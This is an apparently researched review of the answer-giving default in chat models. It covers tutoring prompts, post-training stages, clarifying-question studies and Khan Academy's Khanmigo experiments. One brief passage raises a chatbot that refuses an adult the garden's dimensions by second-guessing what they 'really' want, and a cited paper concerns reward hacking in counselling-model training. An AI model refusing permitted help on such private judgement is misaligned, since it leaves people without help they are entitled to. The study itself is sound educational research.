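# Tutoring prompts and fine-tuning as tests of how fixed answer-giving is in language models

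## The answer-giving default and what a test of it can show

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually explain or solve a problem outright unless told otherwise, even when the person asking is a student with homework to finish. This tendency is the direct-help default. Since 2023, companies and university researchers have tried to turn chat models into tutors that guide students without giving them the answer, either by writing instructions for the model or by training it further. Both methods have to overcome the default, and the amount of work this takes is evidence of how firmly training has set it.

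A 9th-grade algebra student might be asked to find the dimensions of a rectangular garden that is 3 metres longer than it is wide and has an area of 40 square metres. An assistant that solves the problem calls the width w, writes w(w + 3) = 40, rearranges this to w² + 3w − 40 = 0, factors the left side into (w + 8)(w − 5), discards the negative root and reports a garden 5 metres wide and 8 metres long. A tutor instead points out that the description has to become an equation and asks the student how to begin.

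The problem comes from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave. In OpenAI's version the developer has instructed the model to act as a tutor and give only hints, and the student orders it to ignore that and solve the problem. OpenAI marks the guiding reply as compliant and the solving reply as a violation. Take the developer's instruction away, though, and nothing outranks the student's request, so by the same rules the model should solve the problem. (The document describes an aim. OpenAI admits in it that its production models do not yet fully match.)

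### From text predictor to assistant

A chat model starts out as a network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of writing. Its developers adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make these predictions more accurate. At this stage, the network will continue any text it is given. After the garden problem, it may produce a solution or more problems of the same sort, because textbooks contain both.

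Everything after this is post-training, which turns the predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. People, or other models used in their place, then compare two responses to the same message and pick the better one. Developers use these preferences to train a reward model, a second network that scores responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the chat model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the chat model becomes more likely to produce responses like those that scored well. This combination of preference feedback and RL is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A company's written aims can guide this process. The first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) was meant to guide researchers and the hired labelers who produce RLHF data.

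A system prompt works differently. It is text that the developer places before the conversation, and the model processes it along with the student's messages every time it produces a reply. The parameters stay as they were. Any text in front of a model influences what comes next, but the system prompt's authority over the user comes from post-training, in which developers reward the model for obeying such text even when a user objects. OpenAI sets out a whole ranking, with its own fixed rules at the top, then its own system messages, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and at the bottom a layer of guidelines that mere context can override. (What most of the tutoring literature calls a system prompt is, in OpenAI's vocabulary, a developer message.)

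### When a tutor should help

The question of whether a tutor should hold back predates chat models. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who studied tutoring software for school mathematics, named it the assistance dilemma in 2007. Too little help leaves a learner stuck, and too much replaces the effort the student would have learned from. They did not expect either the advocates of direct instruction or those of discovery to be proved right. In a passage quoted in LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma*, they argue that the best level of help depends on the goal of the lesson and on what the student already knows. A student who has never met a quadratic equation may need to see one solved from start to finish, while one who has solved ten may need only a prompt such as "what next?"

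Giving a student a full solution can be good teaching. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026), a paper on the design of AI maths tutors, reviews research on worked examples and concludes that students learn from them, provided they explain to themselves why each step holds. It also finds that students overuse help that is too easy to get and give up on help that takes too much effort. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) warns that withholding help may frustrate students into bypassing the tutor altogether, which is easy when they can use an ordinary chatbot instead.

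Teachers' judgements of real lessons support the same conclusion. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues asked experienced maths teachers to read 122 transcripts of one-on-one online tutoring by humans and mark the moments where the tutor faced a real choice. Going by the teachers' comments, 738 of these moments called for more support and 260 for a push towards harder thinking. Because the teachers chose the moments, the ratio is weak evidence about tutoring in general, but a tutor that always withheld help would have been wrong at most of them. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks because they reward a model for withholding help whatever the situation.

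Human tutors over-help too. *TutorMoments-Preview*, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) project page for the same work, scores the original tutors at those decision points. They gave appropriate support in about 46% of the moments that called for it, but an appropriate push in only 18% of the moments that called for one. These figures are low partly because the teachers looked for moments when the tutoring could have gone better. Models seem to over-help more than people do. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had language models and people act as a teacher watching a simulated student work on debugging, mathematics and brain teasers. The models stepped in earlier and more often, and tended to give complete solutions where people gave targeted hints.

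### Four questions about "fixed"

To call the default fixed could mean several things, and an experiment that measures one of them may be silent on the others.

The most basic question is whether the behaviour can change at all, and testing this requires a baseline and a scale. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines "default" as use without any explicit teaching instructions and sorts replies into five levels. Replies at the lowest level contain no real help with the task. Replies at the next three levels, in ascending order, prompt the student to reason, hint at a relevant concept or the location of an error, and explain an approach the student must still apply. Replies at the top level give a complete solution. In the logs of one university course, more than 95% of replies fell into the top two levels, so a tutoring prompt that works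 should visibly move replies down the scale. Another common measure is answer leakage, the share of conversations in which a tutor discloses a solution it was instructed to withhold.

AI Singapore's *GPT-4* (2024) reproduces an exchange in which GPT-4 has a three-sentence system prompt that forbids giving the answer. GPT-4 responds to a pair of linear equations with a question and declines when the student demands the answer. This single polished exchange shows that GPT-4 can withhold an answer under such a prompt, but not how often it does.

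The next question is how small an intervention is enough to change the default. A sentence in a system prompt takes almost no effort, a page of rules takes some thought, SFT requires example dialogues and computing time, and RL also requires a way of scoring replies. If a sentence is enough, the default is only weakly fixed, but the result can depend on which sentence is tried. Zhang and colleagues ran models under two prompts, one that told the model to use everything it knew about great tutoring and one that spelled out the trade-off between supporting a student and pushing for harder thinking. With the vaguer prompt, the models often gave too much support and rarely pushed. With the explicit one they did substantially better, although large differences between models remained. Some of that gain may have come from the explicit prompt describing what the researchers score. Even so, the two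 prompts took about the same effort to write, and testing only the vaguer one would have made the default seem much harder to change than it is.

The answer-giving default is more deeply set if changing it harms the model's other abilities. Training a model to ask more questions could make it worse at algebra, and a tutor that cannot factor w² + 3w − 40 will not notice when a student factors it wrongly. The training could also make the model ask questions where nobody wants them. This worry about "forgetting" is one reason Google's team, in *LearnLM* (2024), mixed its tutoring data into general post-training.

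The final question is whether the change lasts through a conversation. A tutor that asks a good first question but gives away the 5 metres in its sixth reply has withheld very little. Tests of single replies cannot detect this, and tests of short conversations barely can. Zhang and colleagues scored simulated conversations with three tutor turns each, which are enough to show how a model opens but too few to show how it responds to a student who has asked for the answer four times.

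Lee and colleagues rightly treat whether students learn more as a separate question from whether the help has changed. One measure of learning is the solve-rate gain, which is how much more often a student, real or simulated, solves a problem after a tutoring dialogue than before it. A prompt could eliminate answer leakage and still produce no solve-rate gain.

### Four places the default could come from

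At least four things could cause models to give answers by default. All of them may contribute in a given model, but they lead to different expectations about how prompts and further training would affect the default.

**Preference feedback.** A rater comparing two replies to the garden problem sees a finished solution and a question. The solution looks complete, and the rater, unlike the student, does not need to learn how to solve quadratics. If raters pick the solution often enough, the reward model will score completeness highly, and RL will train the tutor to give full solutions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training which rewards helpfulness may fit badly with teaching, but they did not test this. If they are right, answer-giving should be stronger after RL than after SFT alone. A tutoring system prompt should work for a while and then weaken as the student gets annoyed, because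 RL rewarded replies that please the user. New preference feedback should be a good remedy if the raters value hints, which depends partly on their instructions. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) used a language model to rate tutor replies and gave it either a basic prompt or one with guidelines, including that a strong reply avoids simply giving away the answer. Judgements made under such guidelines could train a reward model to score answer-giving lower.

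**Instruction following.** Instruction following is a model's ability to do what its system prompt or user tells it to do. On this account, the model solves the problem because the student wrote "solve this", and no bias towards complete answers is needed to explain it. A plain system prompt should then be enough to change the behaviour, students who ask for a hint should get one, and the models that follow instructions best should be the most reliable tutors. Further training should help mainly by making models more obedient. Failures should occur mostly when a student's later demand contradicts the developer's rule at the start of the conversation.

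OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) calls for models that understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the relevant passage. It criticises a model that follows instructions "only literally, or optimizes for immediate approval", which covers both literal instruction following and the likely effect of preference feedback. The same passage warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. This warning applies to a chatbot that refuses to give the garden's dimensions to an adult who is buying a fence.

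**Imitation.** Language models may default to giving answers because they imitate their training text, and in most writing an answer follows a question. Textbooks print worked solutions and forum users solve each other's problems, while transcripts of patient tutoring are scarce. SFT examples often have the same form, with a user who asks and an assistant who answers. If imitation is the source, the base model should already have the habit before any preference feedback. A system prompt should work unevenly, and the model might sound like a tutor but only add a cheerful question after a complete explanation. SFT on tutoring dialogues should change the habit a great deal because it supplies the missing kind of text. It should also pass on the tutors' faults, including their reluctance to push students.

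**The immediate context.** Gold and Geng describe a homework assistant built on GPT-4 for a data science course of 127 students at Boston University. The assistant was given the assignments and their solutions and told not to give answers directly, so its context contained the text it was meant to withhold. Even without an answer key, a model that can do the garden problem can produce the solution in a few lines. An ordinary chat set-up also has no lesson planner, no record of what the student has mastered and no list of steps to leave for later. If the immediate context is the source of answer-giving, changing the set-up should work where rewording the prompt fails. A developer could remove the solution from the prompt, or add a separate program that chooses the next step and passes only that step to the model. The model should leak answers more often as a conversation gets longer and contains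 more of the solution. Further training on isolated replies should do little, because it doesn't supply a plan that spans several replies.

### Why ease of change does not identify the source

Even if one sentence in a system prompt removes the default, the default may be more than a weak habit or obedience to the user. OpenAI writes that it prefers to place as many of its instructions as possible at the level that context can override. A company that works this way may train a default into a model heavily and train the model just as heavily to drop it on request, so the ease of the switch would itself be a product of training. The instruction-following account predicts that a tutoring prompt will work, but the prompt would also work if raters had rewarded complete answers in ordinary chats and hints in chats with a tutoring prompt. Failure is ambiguous as well, since a small model may give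 away the answer simply because it cannot write a useful hint.

A more direct approach is to compare one model at different stages of its training. *Can LLMs Even Teach*, a blog post by a former teaching assistant, does this with Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model available both before and after post-training. The post identifies a direction in the model's internal activity that separates guiding replies from telling ones, and compares it with the direction in which post-training shifted the model. The two were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.029 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 no relation). Two random directions in the model's 2,304-dimensional activity typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative, so the result is roughly what one would see if post-training had nothing to do with teaching. It is too weak to support the post's interpretation that post-training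 leaves the ability to teach unsupported and even pulls against Socratic behaviour.

The causal test also found no effect. Pushing the model along the teaching direction while it wrote left the share of Socratic replies at 6% across 200 cases. The test used the version without post-training, so the 6% is weak evidence for imitation, though a model this small may not be capable of much tutoring without post-training anyway. The post-trained version had gone through both SFT and RLHF, and the author acknowledges that the comparison cannot separate their effects. Separating them requires a copy of the model saved between the two stages, which most developers of commercial chat models do not release.

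## Where answer-giving appears in use and in training

### A course with no tutoring instructions

The 95% figure comes from an introductory AI course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, taught in autumn 2024 and spring 2025. Students could use a chat assistant while they worked on seven programming assignments. The assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and its whole system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." In August 2026, Lee and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea reported how much help the model had given in 14,637 replies to 203 students, using logs that another team had published as a dataset called StudyChat.

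| Level | What the reply does | Replies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Gives no real help with the task | 322 | 2.2% |
| Prompting | Asks the student to reason or try first | 288 | 2.0% |
| Hinting | Names a relevant concept or the place of an error | 43 | 0.3% |
| Explaining | Explains an approach the student must still apply | 5,899 | 40.3% |
| Solving | Gives a complete solution the student can use as it stands | 8,085 | 55.2% |

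On this scale, telling a student to turn the garden's description into an equation is a hint, and writing out the factorisation is a solution. Over two semesters the model gave 43 hints.

GPT-4o-mini both wrote the replies and sorted them. To check the sorting, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 replies. They agreed on 95% and settled the rest by discussion. The model's labels matched their final ones on about 76%. Most of its errors confused explanations with complete solutions. It marked 57 complete solutions as explanations but only 9 explanations as complete solutions. If the same error rates hold across the full set, the true share of complete solutions is closer to 65% than 55%.

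The table is less reliable for the low levels. The model put three of the 300 checked replies in the prompting level, and the researchers disagreed with it on all three. But the overall pattern holds, because the researchers placed 291 of the 300 in the top two levels even though they had picked extra replies from the rare low levels. The count leaves out the last reply of every conversation, because Lee and colleagues wanted to see what students did next. If students tended to leave once they had working code, the count also misses some complete solutions.

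The 95% figure overstates how often the model did the students' work. Nearly a third of the replies answered conceptual questions, such as what cross-validation is, where the student had asked only for an explanation. But when students asked the model to write something, usually code, about 80% of the replies were complete solutions, as would be expected if the model simply did what users asked.

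Obedience to students' requests explains the remaining replies less well. About 40% of the replies to conceptual questions were also complete solutions to the student's task, as were about 64% of the replies to students who had only supplied context, such as an error message or a piece of code. In some of these cases the model surely guessed correctly what the student wanted. Pasting in an error message is an implicit request for a fix, and the conceptual category includes questions about Python libraries, where the natural answer is a line of code the student can copy. The categories are too broad to separate these cases from those where the model gave more than the student wanted.

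The logs are weak evidence on whether the help harmed students' learning. Adding a student's average level of help to a prediction of their exam scores explained only 1 to 2 percentage points more of the variation, and the effect was not statistically significant for any of the three exams. Nearly every reply was in the top two levels, so the level of help varied little. The logs also come from only one programming course, which used one small model that is now two years old.

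### Ordinary chats

A similar excess appears outside courses. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models. Grounding is the work people do in conversation to make sure they understand each other. The assistant gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of its turns, compared with 5% in a set of conversations where a person played the assistant.

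The paper puts more emphasis on how rarely the assistants asked clarifying questions, which they did in only 2% of turns, a third of the users' rate. But the people who played the assistant also asked them in just 2% of turns. The tasks differ between the datasets, so neither comparison between models and people is clean. Taken at face value, the models were unusual in how much they answered, but they asked clarifying questions about as rarely as people in the same role.

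### Models in a teacher's place

Identifying which stage of training made a model answer this way takes more than logs from the finished model. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) came closer in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* by testing models at several stages. They took 100 written conversations from each of three collections: English lessons between a teacher and a student, emotional support chats, and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. For each message by the teacher, supporter or persuader, they gave a model the real conversation up to that point and a short instruction, such as to play a therapist, and had it write the next message. They could then compare the model's message with the human's, since both followed the same history. Each new turn used the human conversation again, so a model's earlier messages never affected its later ones.

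GPT-4 labelled the messages for three moves: follow-up questions, which ask for more about something the other person has said; clarifying questions, which check what the other person meant; and acknowledgements, which only show understanding, such as "I see". Shaikh and colleagues counted how often each move occurred and used Cohen's kappa to measure how far the models made it at the same points as the humans did. On the paper's scale, kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 100 when it is complete.

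GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was on average 77.5% less likely than the human experts to make one of these moves. But in the lessons, the only teaching data in the study, it asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did (in 11.6% of its messages, against 12.0% of theirs). These questions matter most for tutoring, though the model seldom asked them at the moments the teachers chose (a kappa of 17). It also asked far fewer clarifying questions than the teachers (0.6% against 3.8%) and gave far fewer acknowledgements (5.7% against 16.6%).

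To look for the cause, the researchers then compared models using only the emotional support chats.

| Who wrote the next message | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Agreement with the human on follow-ups (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporter | 27.9% | 12.9% | 36 (between two other people) |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 29.4% | 1.5% | 22 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.8% | 1.1% | 12 |
| GPT-4 | 12.3% | 1.2% | 11 |
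| Mistral 7B after SFT | 20.0% | 12.1% | 18 |
| Mistral 7B after SFT and DPO | 16.0% | 19.1% | 15 |
| Llama 7B, no post-training | 15.6% | 15.3% | 18 |
| Llama 7B after SFT | 15.2% | 16.7% | 19 |
| Llama 7B after SFT and DPO | 11.2% | 16.1% | 12 |
| Llama 7B after SFT and PPO | 12.1% | 14.1% | 13 |

Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 Instruct, which was trained with the company's older procedure, asked follow-up questions at about the human rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 asked them less than half as often. Something in the newer training probably contributed to the difference, but the models are closed and the comparison doesn't show what it was.

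### Before and after preference training

The Mistral and Llama rows are more informative because their training stages are known. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more probable relative to the other, without a separate reward model. Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, with SFT on example conversations and then with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons judged by a language model. They saved ten copies of the model during each stage.

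SFT did not consistently change how well the model's moves matched the human's. During DPO, the match steadily worsened for all three moves, with correlations between training steps and agreement of −0.70 to −0.89. The researchers started DPO from the SFT checkpoint with the highest agreement, and a checkpoint chosen for its high score tends to score lower on the next test even without further training. This could explain an initial drop, but less easily a decline that continued through the run.

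Follow-up questions fell from 20.0% to 16.0% between the SFT model and the DPO model, with margins of error of about 3 points on each figure, while acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1%. By the paper's definition, an acknowledgement contains nothing else, so nearly a fifth of the DPO model's messages offered no advice or solution. The rise in acknowledgements in this pair of models fits poorly with the idea that preference training simply pushes a model to finish the task.

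The Llama models come from Archangel, a suite that another team trained to compare methods, and the preference data used to train them included real human judgements. Some of the models were trained with DPO and others with PPO, a standard RL algorithm. Follow-up questions fell again, from 15.2% after SFT to 11.2% with DPO and 12.1% with PPO. Acknowledgements also fell slightly, whereas they had risen in the Mistral model.

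The suite also includes the model before any post-training. It asked follow-up questions in 15.6% of messages, against 27.9% for the human supporters, and DPO eventually lowered the rate to 11.2%. About three-quarters of the final gap with the human supporters was therefore there before anyone had trained the model to be an assistant, even though it had a human supporter's earlier messages to imitate. Drawing on other researchers' work, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues later suggested that this happens because pre-training text already contains a great deal of instruction-following, and models lean towards it even without training to follow instructions. This evidence suggests that preference training strengthened a habit that came mostly from imitation, at least in one 7-billion-parameter model playing a counsellor.

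Shaikh and colleagues also searched UltraFeedback for a signal that could teach a model not to ask questions. They found questions in 13.77% of the preferred responses and 18.35% of the dispreferred ones. With this many comparisons, the difference is far too large to be chance, and a model trained on these pairs would see questions slightly more often in the dispreferred responses. However, the count is crude because it includes every question, even rhetorical ones and offers of more help at the end of an answer. It also does not show whether the judge disliked questions or weaker responses happened to contain more of them. Because the judge was a language model, the finding is not direct evidence of what human raters prefer.

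Shaikh and colleagues also tried a system prompt that told GPT-3.5 Turbo to ask clarifying and follow-up questions and to acknowledge what people said, but not to overdo it. Follow-up questions rose from 10.8% to 42.3% of messages, about one and a half times the human supporters' rate. The researchers conclude that the gap is a fundamental problem that prompting alone will not easily fix. Their results support the prompt slightly more than this conclusion suggests. Agreement on where to ask follow-ups rose from a kappa of 12 to 26, while two people given the same task reached only about 36. For clarifying questions, agreement stayed at or below chance. A few sentences of instruction changed how much the model asked but only partly improved its timing.

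### Judging one reply at a time

Raters may prefer a finished answer partly because they judge one reply at a time and never see how the conversation would have continued if the model had asked a question. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) argue in *STaR-GATE* that this is why preference training teaches models to answer without finding out what the user needs. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) offer the same explanation in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, but call it speculation.

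*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply writes the function but guesses wrongly at what the user wants, and the other asks about the details. A language model that scored each reply for immediate helpfulness rated the finished function higher. A score based on the next two or three exchanges was much higher for the questions, because that conversation ended in working code. The researchers chose this single example, but it clearly shows how scoring for immediate helpfulness can favor answering over asking.

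Their training method builds on that forward-looking score. For each candidate reply, another model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The candidate's reward is the average score of the conversations that follow from it, where

score = success at the task − a penalty for length + a rating for interactivity.

After such training on coding tasks, Llama 3.1 8B asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions in a separate reading test, up from 16.3%. GPT-4o did so on 15.4%. The training also increased Llama's unnecessary requests for clarification, from about 10% of clear questions to about 28%.

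These results show that a longer view produces more questions, but not whether the short view had suppressed them. The experiment by Zhang, Knox and Choi comes nearest to testing that. They trained three small models to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous factual queries, then used DPO to improve the questions in two ways. One used an existing reward model trained on millions of single-turn comparisons. The other simulated the user's reply and ranked each question by whether the model's next answer was the one that user wanted. They scored the systems out of 100 on how well the final answers covered what different users had meant.

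| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| One exchange of look-ahead | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Looking ahead helped all three models, and the single-turn reward model did no consistent harm. But every candidate in this comparison was a question, so the experiment doesn't show whether the single-turn reward model would have favoured a direct answer. In a further test, the models could either ask or answer. Training with look-ahead raised the share of queries on which Llama 2 asked a question from 12% to 56%, with smaller rises for the other two models. The researchers didn't run a single-turn version of that test, which would be the most useful evidence for the argument.

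*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) provides a counterexample to the single-turn argument. It describes a counselling model trained with a reward model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists. The reward model scored one reply at a time, yet training against it encouraged questions. These were often bad, with several packed into one message or a choice between two options tacked onto the end. The same habits appeared when the researchers had the model hold conversations of up to four replies and averaged the scores. Each score still applied to a single reply, so this setup lacked the longer view that Wu and colleagues built in. The paper does not count questions overall, but it is enough to show that single-turn judging has no fixed bias against asking. Much depends on what the judges think a good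 reply looks like, and psychologists expect a counsellor to ask questions.

Other training methods can also change when a model asks questions. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, found that SFT quickly improved a model's choice between asking and answering, although its final answers remained much weaker than its choices. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) describes multi-turn RL that teaches models to stop when a problem lacks a necessary premise. The simulated user in that set-up always supplied the correct premise when asked. Real users, especially students, will not always do this.

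### Do newer models ask more?

The models in *Grounding Gaps* are now several generations old. In 2025 Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues built a test from real first messages in WildChat, only some of which called for a question. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and others averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. They responded correctly to 96% of the messages that needed no question, but to only 2% of those that did. The small Llama 3.1 8B reached 54% when a separate model predicted which messages would cause trouble and added an instruction to ask in those cases. That suggests the models were able to ask questions but tended not to, or could not tell when to.

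Luo, Huang and colleagues reported much the same in *ClarifyMT-Bench* (December 2025). They tested ten models from six families on simulated conversations with vague, contradictory or mistaken users. The models tended to answer too early, and their decisions got worse as the conversations grew longer.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people search-connected models name in their answers, produced an incidental sign of change in July 2026. In 140 of the replies it collected, the model named nobody because it had asked which Dublin, Warsaw or Amsterdam the user meant. All 140 came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none came from the Google, Perplexity or xAI models. Asking which Dublin someone means is hardly tutoring, but the result suggests that recent models differ a good deal in how readily they ask questions, and that results from 2023 should not be assumed to hold for all of them.

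### A question is not a withheld answer

Most of the evidence on training comes from counting questions, but the direct-help default is about giving answers. A model can factor w² + 3w − 40, state that the garden is 5 metres by 8, and finish with "Would you like to try a similar one?", which counts as a question even though the reply has given the full solution. The reply "Write the area in terms of the width first" leaves the student most of the work without asking a question.

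Clarifying questions are a particularly poor stand-in for tutoring questions. A model asks a clarifying question to get information it needs for a better answer, whereas a tutor who asks how to begin the garden problem already knows and wants the student to do the thinking. The garden problem is completely specified, so a model that had mastered asking clarifying questions would solve it immediately.

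The benchmarks and rewards in this literature support this. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) score a whole conversation by giving a point for settling on what the user meant, then subtracting points for the length of the assistant's messages and for questions that don't help. They rightly insist that a plausible question is not always a useful one. But "useful" here means useful to the assistant, so a good tutor's questions about a clear problem would only lose marks. Wu and colleagues included 200 hard mathematics problems in their tests and counted a conversation as successful if it ended with a correct solution, no matter who had found it. Shorter conversations were better. Training on that score would reward a model for solving the garden problem in its first reply. Scoring the whole conversation removes the bias towards answering too soon when a request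 is unclear, but still rewards answering when it is clear. Changing that requires a different goal, and even if the reward were for the student's later success, the model could earn it by telling the student the answer.

Training a model to ask questions can create the opposite problem by making it worse at answering. Andukuri and colleagues had a model hold practice conversations with simulated users, kept the questions that made a good personalised answer most likely, and fine-tuned the model on those. Its answers got worse when it was trained on the questions alone, and they warn that such a model may end up only ever asking. They fixed this by including the model's own final answers in the training examples, after which judges preferred its responses to the original model's on 72% of tasks.

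The fall in follow-up questions after preference training is indirect evidence about answer-giving, and it comes from counselling, where a reply without a question is often unrequested advice. Lee and colleagues measured answer-giving directly, with a scale that puts a solution in the top level whether or not a question follows it, but they had only one finished model to test. Nobody in either line of work combined the two approaches by giving the Archangel models homework problems and sorting the replies from each training stage into the five levels.

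## System prompts in Khanmigo and ChatGPT study mode

A system prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so the model must already have been capable of any tutoring the prompt produces. Khanmigo, the AI tutor that the education nonprofit Khan Academy launched in March 2023, is an early and unusually well-documented example. Khan Academy staff have described how they built it, and in 2026 they published experiments on live conversations that show which parts of the set-up made the tutor give away answers.

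### Khan Academy's first request

OpenAI gave Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, and Kristen DiCerbo, its chief learning officer, access to GPT-4 in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out. On the podcast CRAFTED., DiCerbo recalls telling OpenAI within the first day that the model was great at answering questions, but Khan Academy wanted it to help students find the answers themselves. OpenAI's staff replied that the model would act more like a tutor if she typed "help me find it myself" before the question.

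The podcast's transcript continues with "And it didn't", which is probably a transcription error for "and it did". DiCerbo's next words are an exclamation, and she told the story as a success to Rick Hess in *Can an AI-Powered Tutor Produce Meaningful Results?* (2025), an interview for Education Week. In that version, a three-sentence instruction tells the model that it is a Socratic tutor (one who teaches by asking questions), that the user is a student, and that it should lead the student to the answers without giving them. DiCerbo said GPT-4 then started doing some of the things good tutors do. The two accounts disagree about whether she thought of tutoring on the first day or after a few days of play, but in both a short instruction changed the model's behaviour at once.

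Making the change reliable took much longer. DiCerbo told Hess that the model replied differently each time it received the same prompt, so her team had to run every prompt repeatedly and check the results. Adding instructions helped only up to a point, because the model began to ignore parts of long prompts at random. For essay feedback, Khan Academy split one long prompt into five, each covering one aspect of the essay.

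### Khan Academy's part in training GPT-4

Khanmigo would be a poor test of prompting if OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 to tutor. Some training of this kind did take place. In the conference talk *Scaling AI in Education*, Shawn Jansepar (2024), then Khan Academy's director of AI and learning, said that a few members of its content team worked inside OpenAI on reinforcement learning, using about a hundred examples of maths tutoring. The notes to his interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution also credit Khan Academy with helping to fine-tune GPT-4. Neither source explains what the examples looked like or whether the model trained on them became the public GPT-4.

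This training cannot explain what DiCerbo saw in September 2022, because she saw it within days of first getting access. The training also did not make GPT-4 act as a tutor by default. In the same talk, Jansepar showed ChatGPT going straight to the answer on an algebra problem where Khanmigo asked leading questions. If the hundred examples had any effect on the public model, they probably made it better at tutoring when prompted to. The first version of Khanmigo therefore tested prompting, but possibly on a model that had already been trained on examples of tutoring.

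### How the tutor works

Khan Academy also released Khanmigo Lite, a reduced version that runs inside ChatGPT. *Tutor Me Prompt*, a web page unaffiliated with Khan Academy, reproduces an extracted copy of Khanmigo Lite's instructions. Khan Academy has not confirmed the copy, and the full Khanmigo uses a different setup, but the text gives a good idea of what a serious tutoring prompt contains.

The prompt first tells the model to respond in the Socratic style and never give the student the answer, a ban it repeats four more times in different words. For word problems, the model must let the student pick out the relevant information and then ask for an algebraic expression. It should not even mention that the area matters in the garden problem. It may still teach by working through a different problem, and it may offer a list of options if a student is stuck on a plain fact.

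The longest passage on withholding answers in Khan Academy's prompt deals with a tutor that gives in gradually. Its length suggests that Khan Academy thought a single sentence would not be enough. In a sample conversation, a student asks about 2x = 4 and answers every question with "I don't know". By its third reply, the tutor has announced that x = 2 and congratulated the student. The prompt forbids this, partly in capital letters. If the student asks for help three times without making any effort, the model should stop giving hints and ask which part of the last hint the student did not understand.

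The full Khanmigo added three things to the instructions, all of them to reduce mathematical errors.

One was hidden working, which DiCerbo calls "AI thoughts". Before replying, the model writes out solutions the student cannot see, so it can compare the student's steps with its own. As Jansepar describes it, the model first writes how the student might have reached their answer and how they should have reached it. A second call to the model uses both to decide how to tutor the student. He said this improved performance dramatically, but gave no figures.

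Khan Academy also gives the model the question, the correct answer and a step-by-step solution when a student asks for help with one of the site's own exercises.

The third addition was a separate mathematics checker, which Khan Academy calls the math agent. It can run calculations in Python, and its findings go into the tutor's context just before the tutor replies. In the version that Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026) describe in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*, the checker ran after every student message, even in history courses.

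Each of these additions gave the tutor more of the solution it was supposed to withhold. Gold and Geng's homework assistant had the same problem, but Khan Academy had enough users to measure the problem's effect.

### Which changes stopped the tutor giving answers away

Between October 2025 and April 2026, Khan Academy ran about 20 substantial product tests covering more than 15 million conversations. In most of them, it randomly assigned each conversation to the existing tutor or a changed one. A language model judged whether the tutor had given away the final answer before the student submitted an attempt. Udeshi and colleagues at Khan Academy report the experiments with the largest effects on their measures. All figures in the table are relative changes, and the paper lists only statistically significant ones.

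| Change to the tutor | Giving away the answer | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's output cut to under 50 words | None listed | Full reply 33% faster; 4.7% more turns per conversation |
| Checker limited to the student's own steps | −85.5% (±5.6) | Cognitive engagement −18.1%; 7.7% more turns |
| Student's level of mastery added to the prompt | −55.2% (±7.4) | 2.8% more turns; simpler language |
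| Main model changed from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 | −96.7% (±4.7) | 9.9% more turns |
| Mastery of prerequisite skills added, with instructions to review them and give a worked example | None listed | Next problem correct 2.7% more often |

The second row is the most informative about where answer-giving came from. The checker had been working out the remaining steps to the solution and advising the tutor on what to do. Khan Academy rewrote the checker's prompt so that it looked only at the math the student had already done. In its blog post, Khan Academy said this change cut giveaways by 50%. The paper's figure of 85.5% includes a correction for the judge's errors, which probably explains the difference.

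Neither publication gives the share of conversations in which the tutor gave the answer away, before or after the change. The two percentages allow a rough estimate, if the 50% is the judge's raw count. The judge catches 71% of real giveaways and wrongly flags 3% of other conversations. If the true rate is p, the share it flags is

0.71p + 0.03(1 − p).

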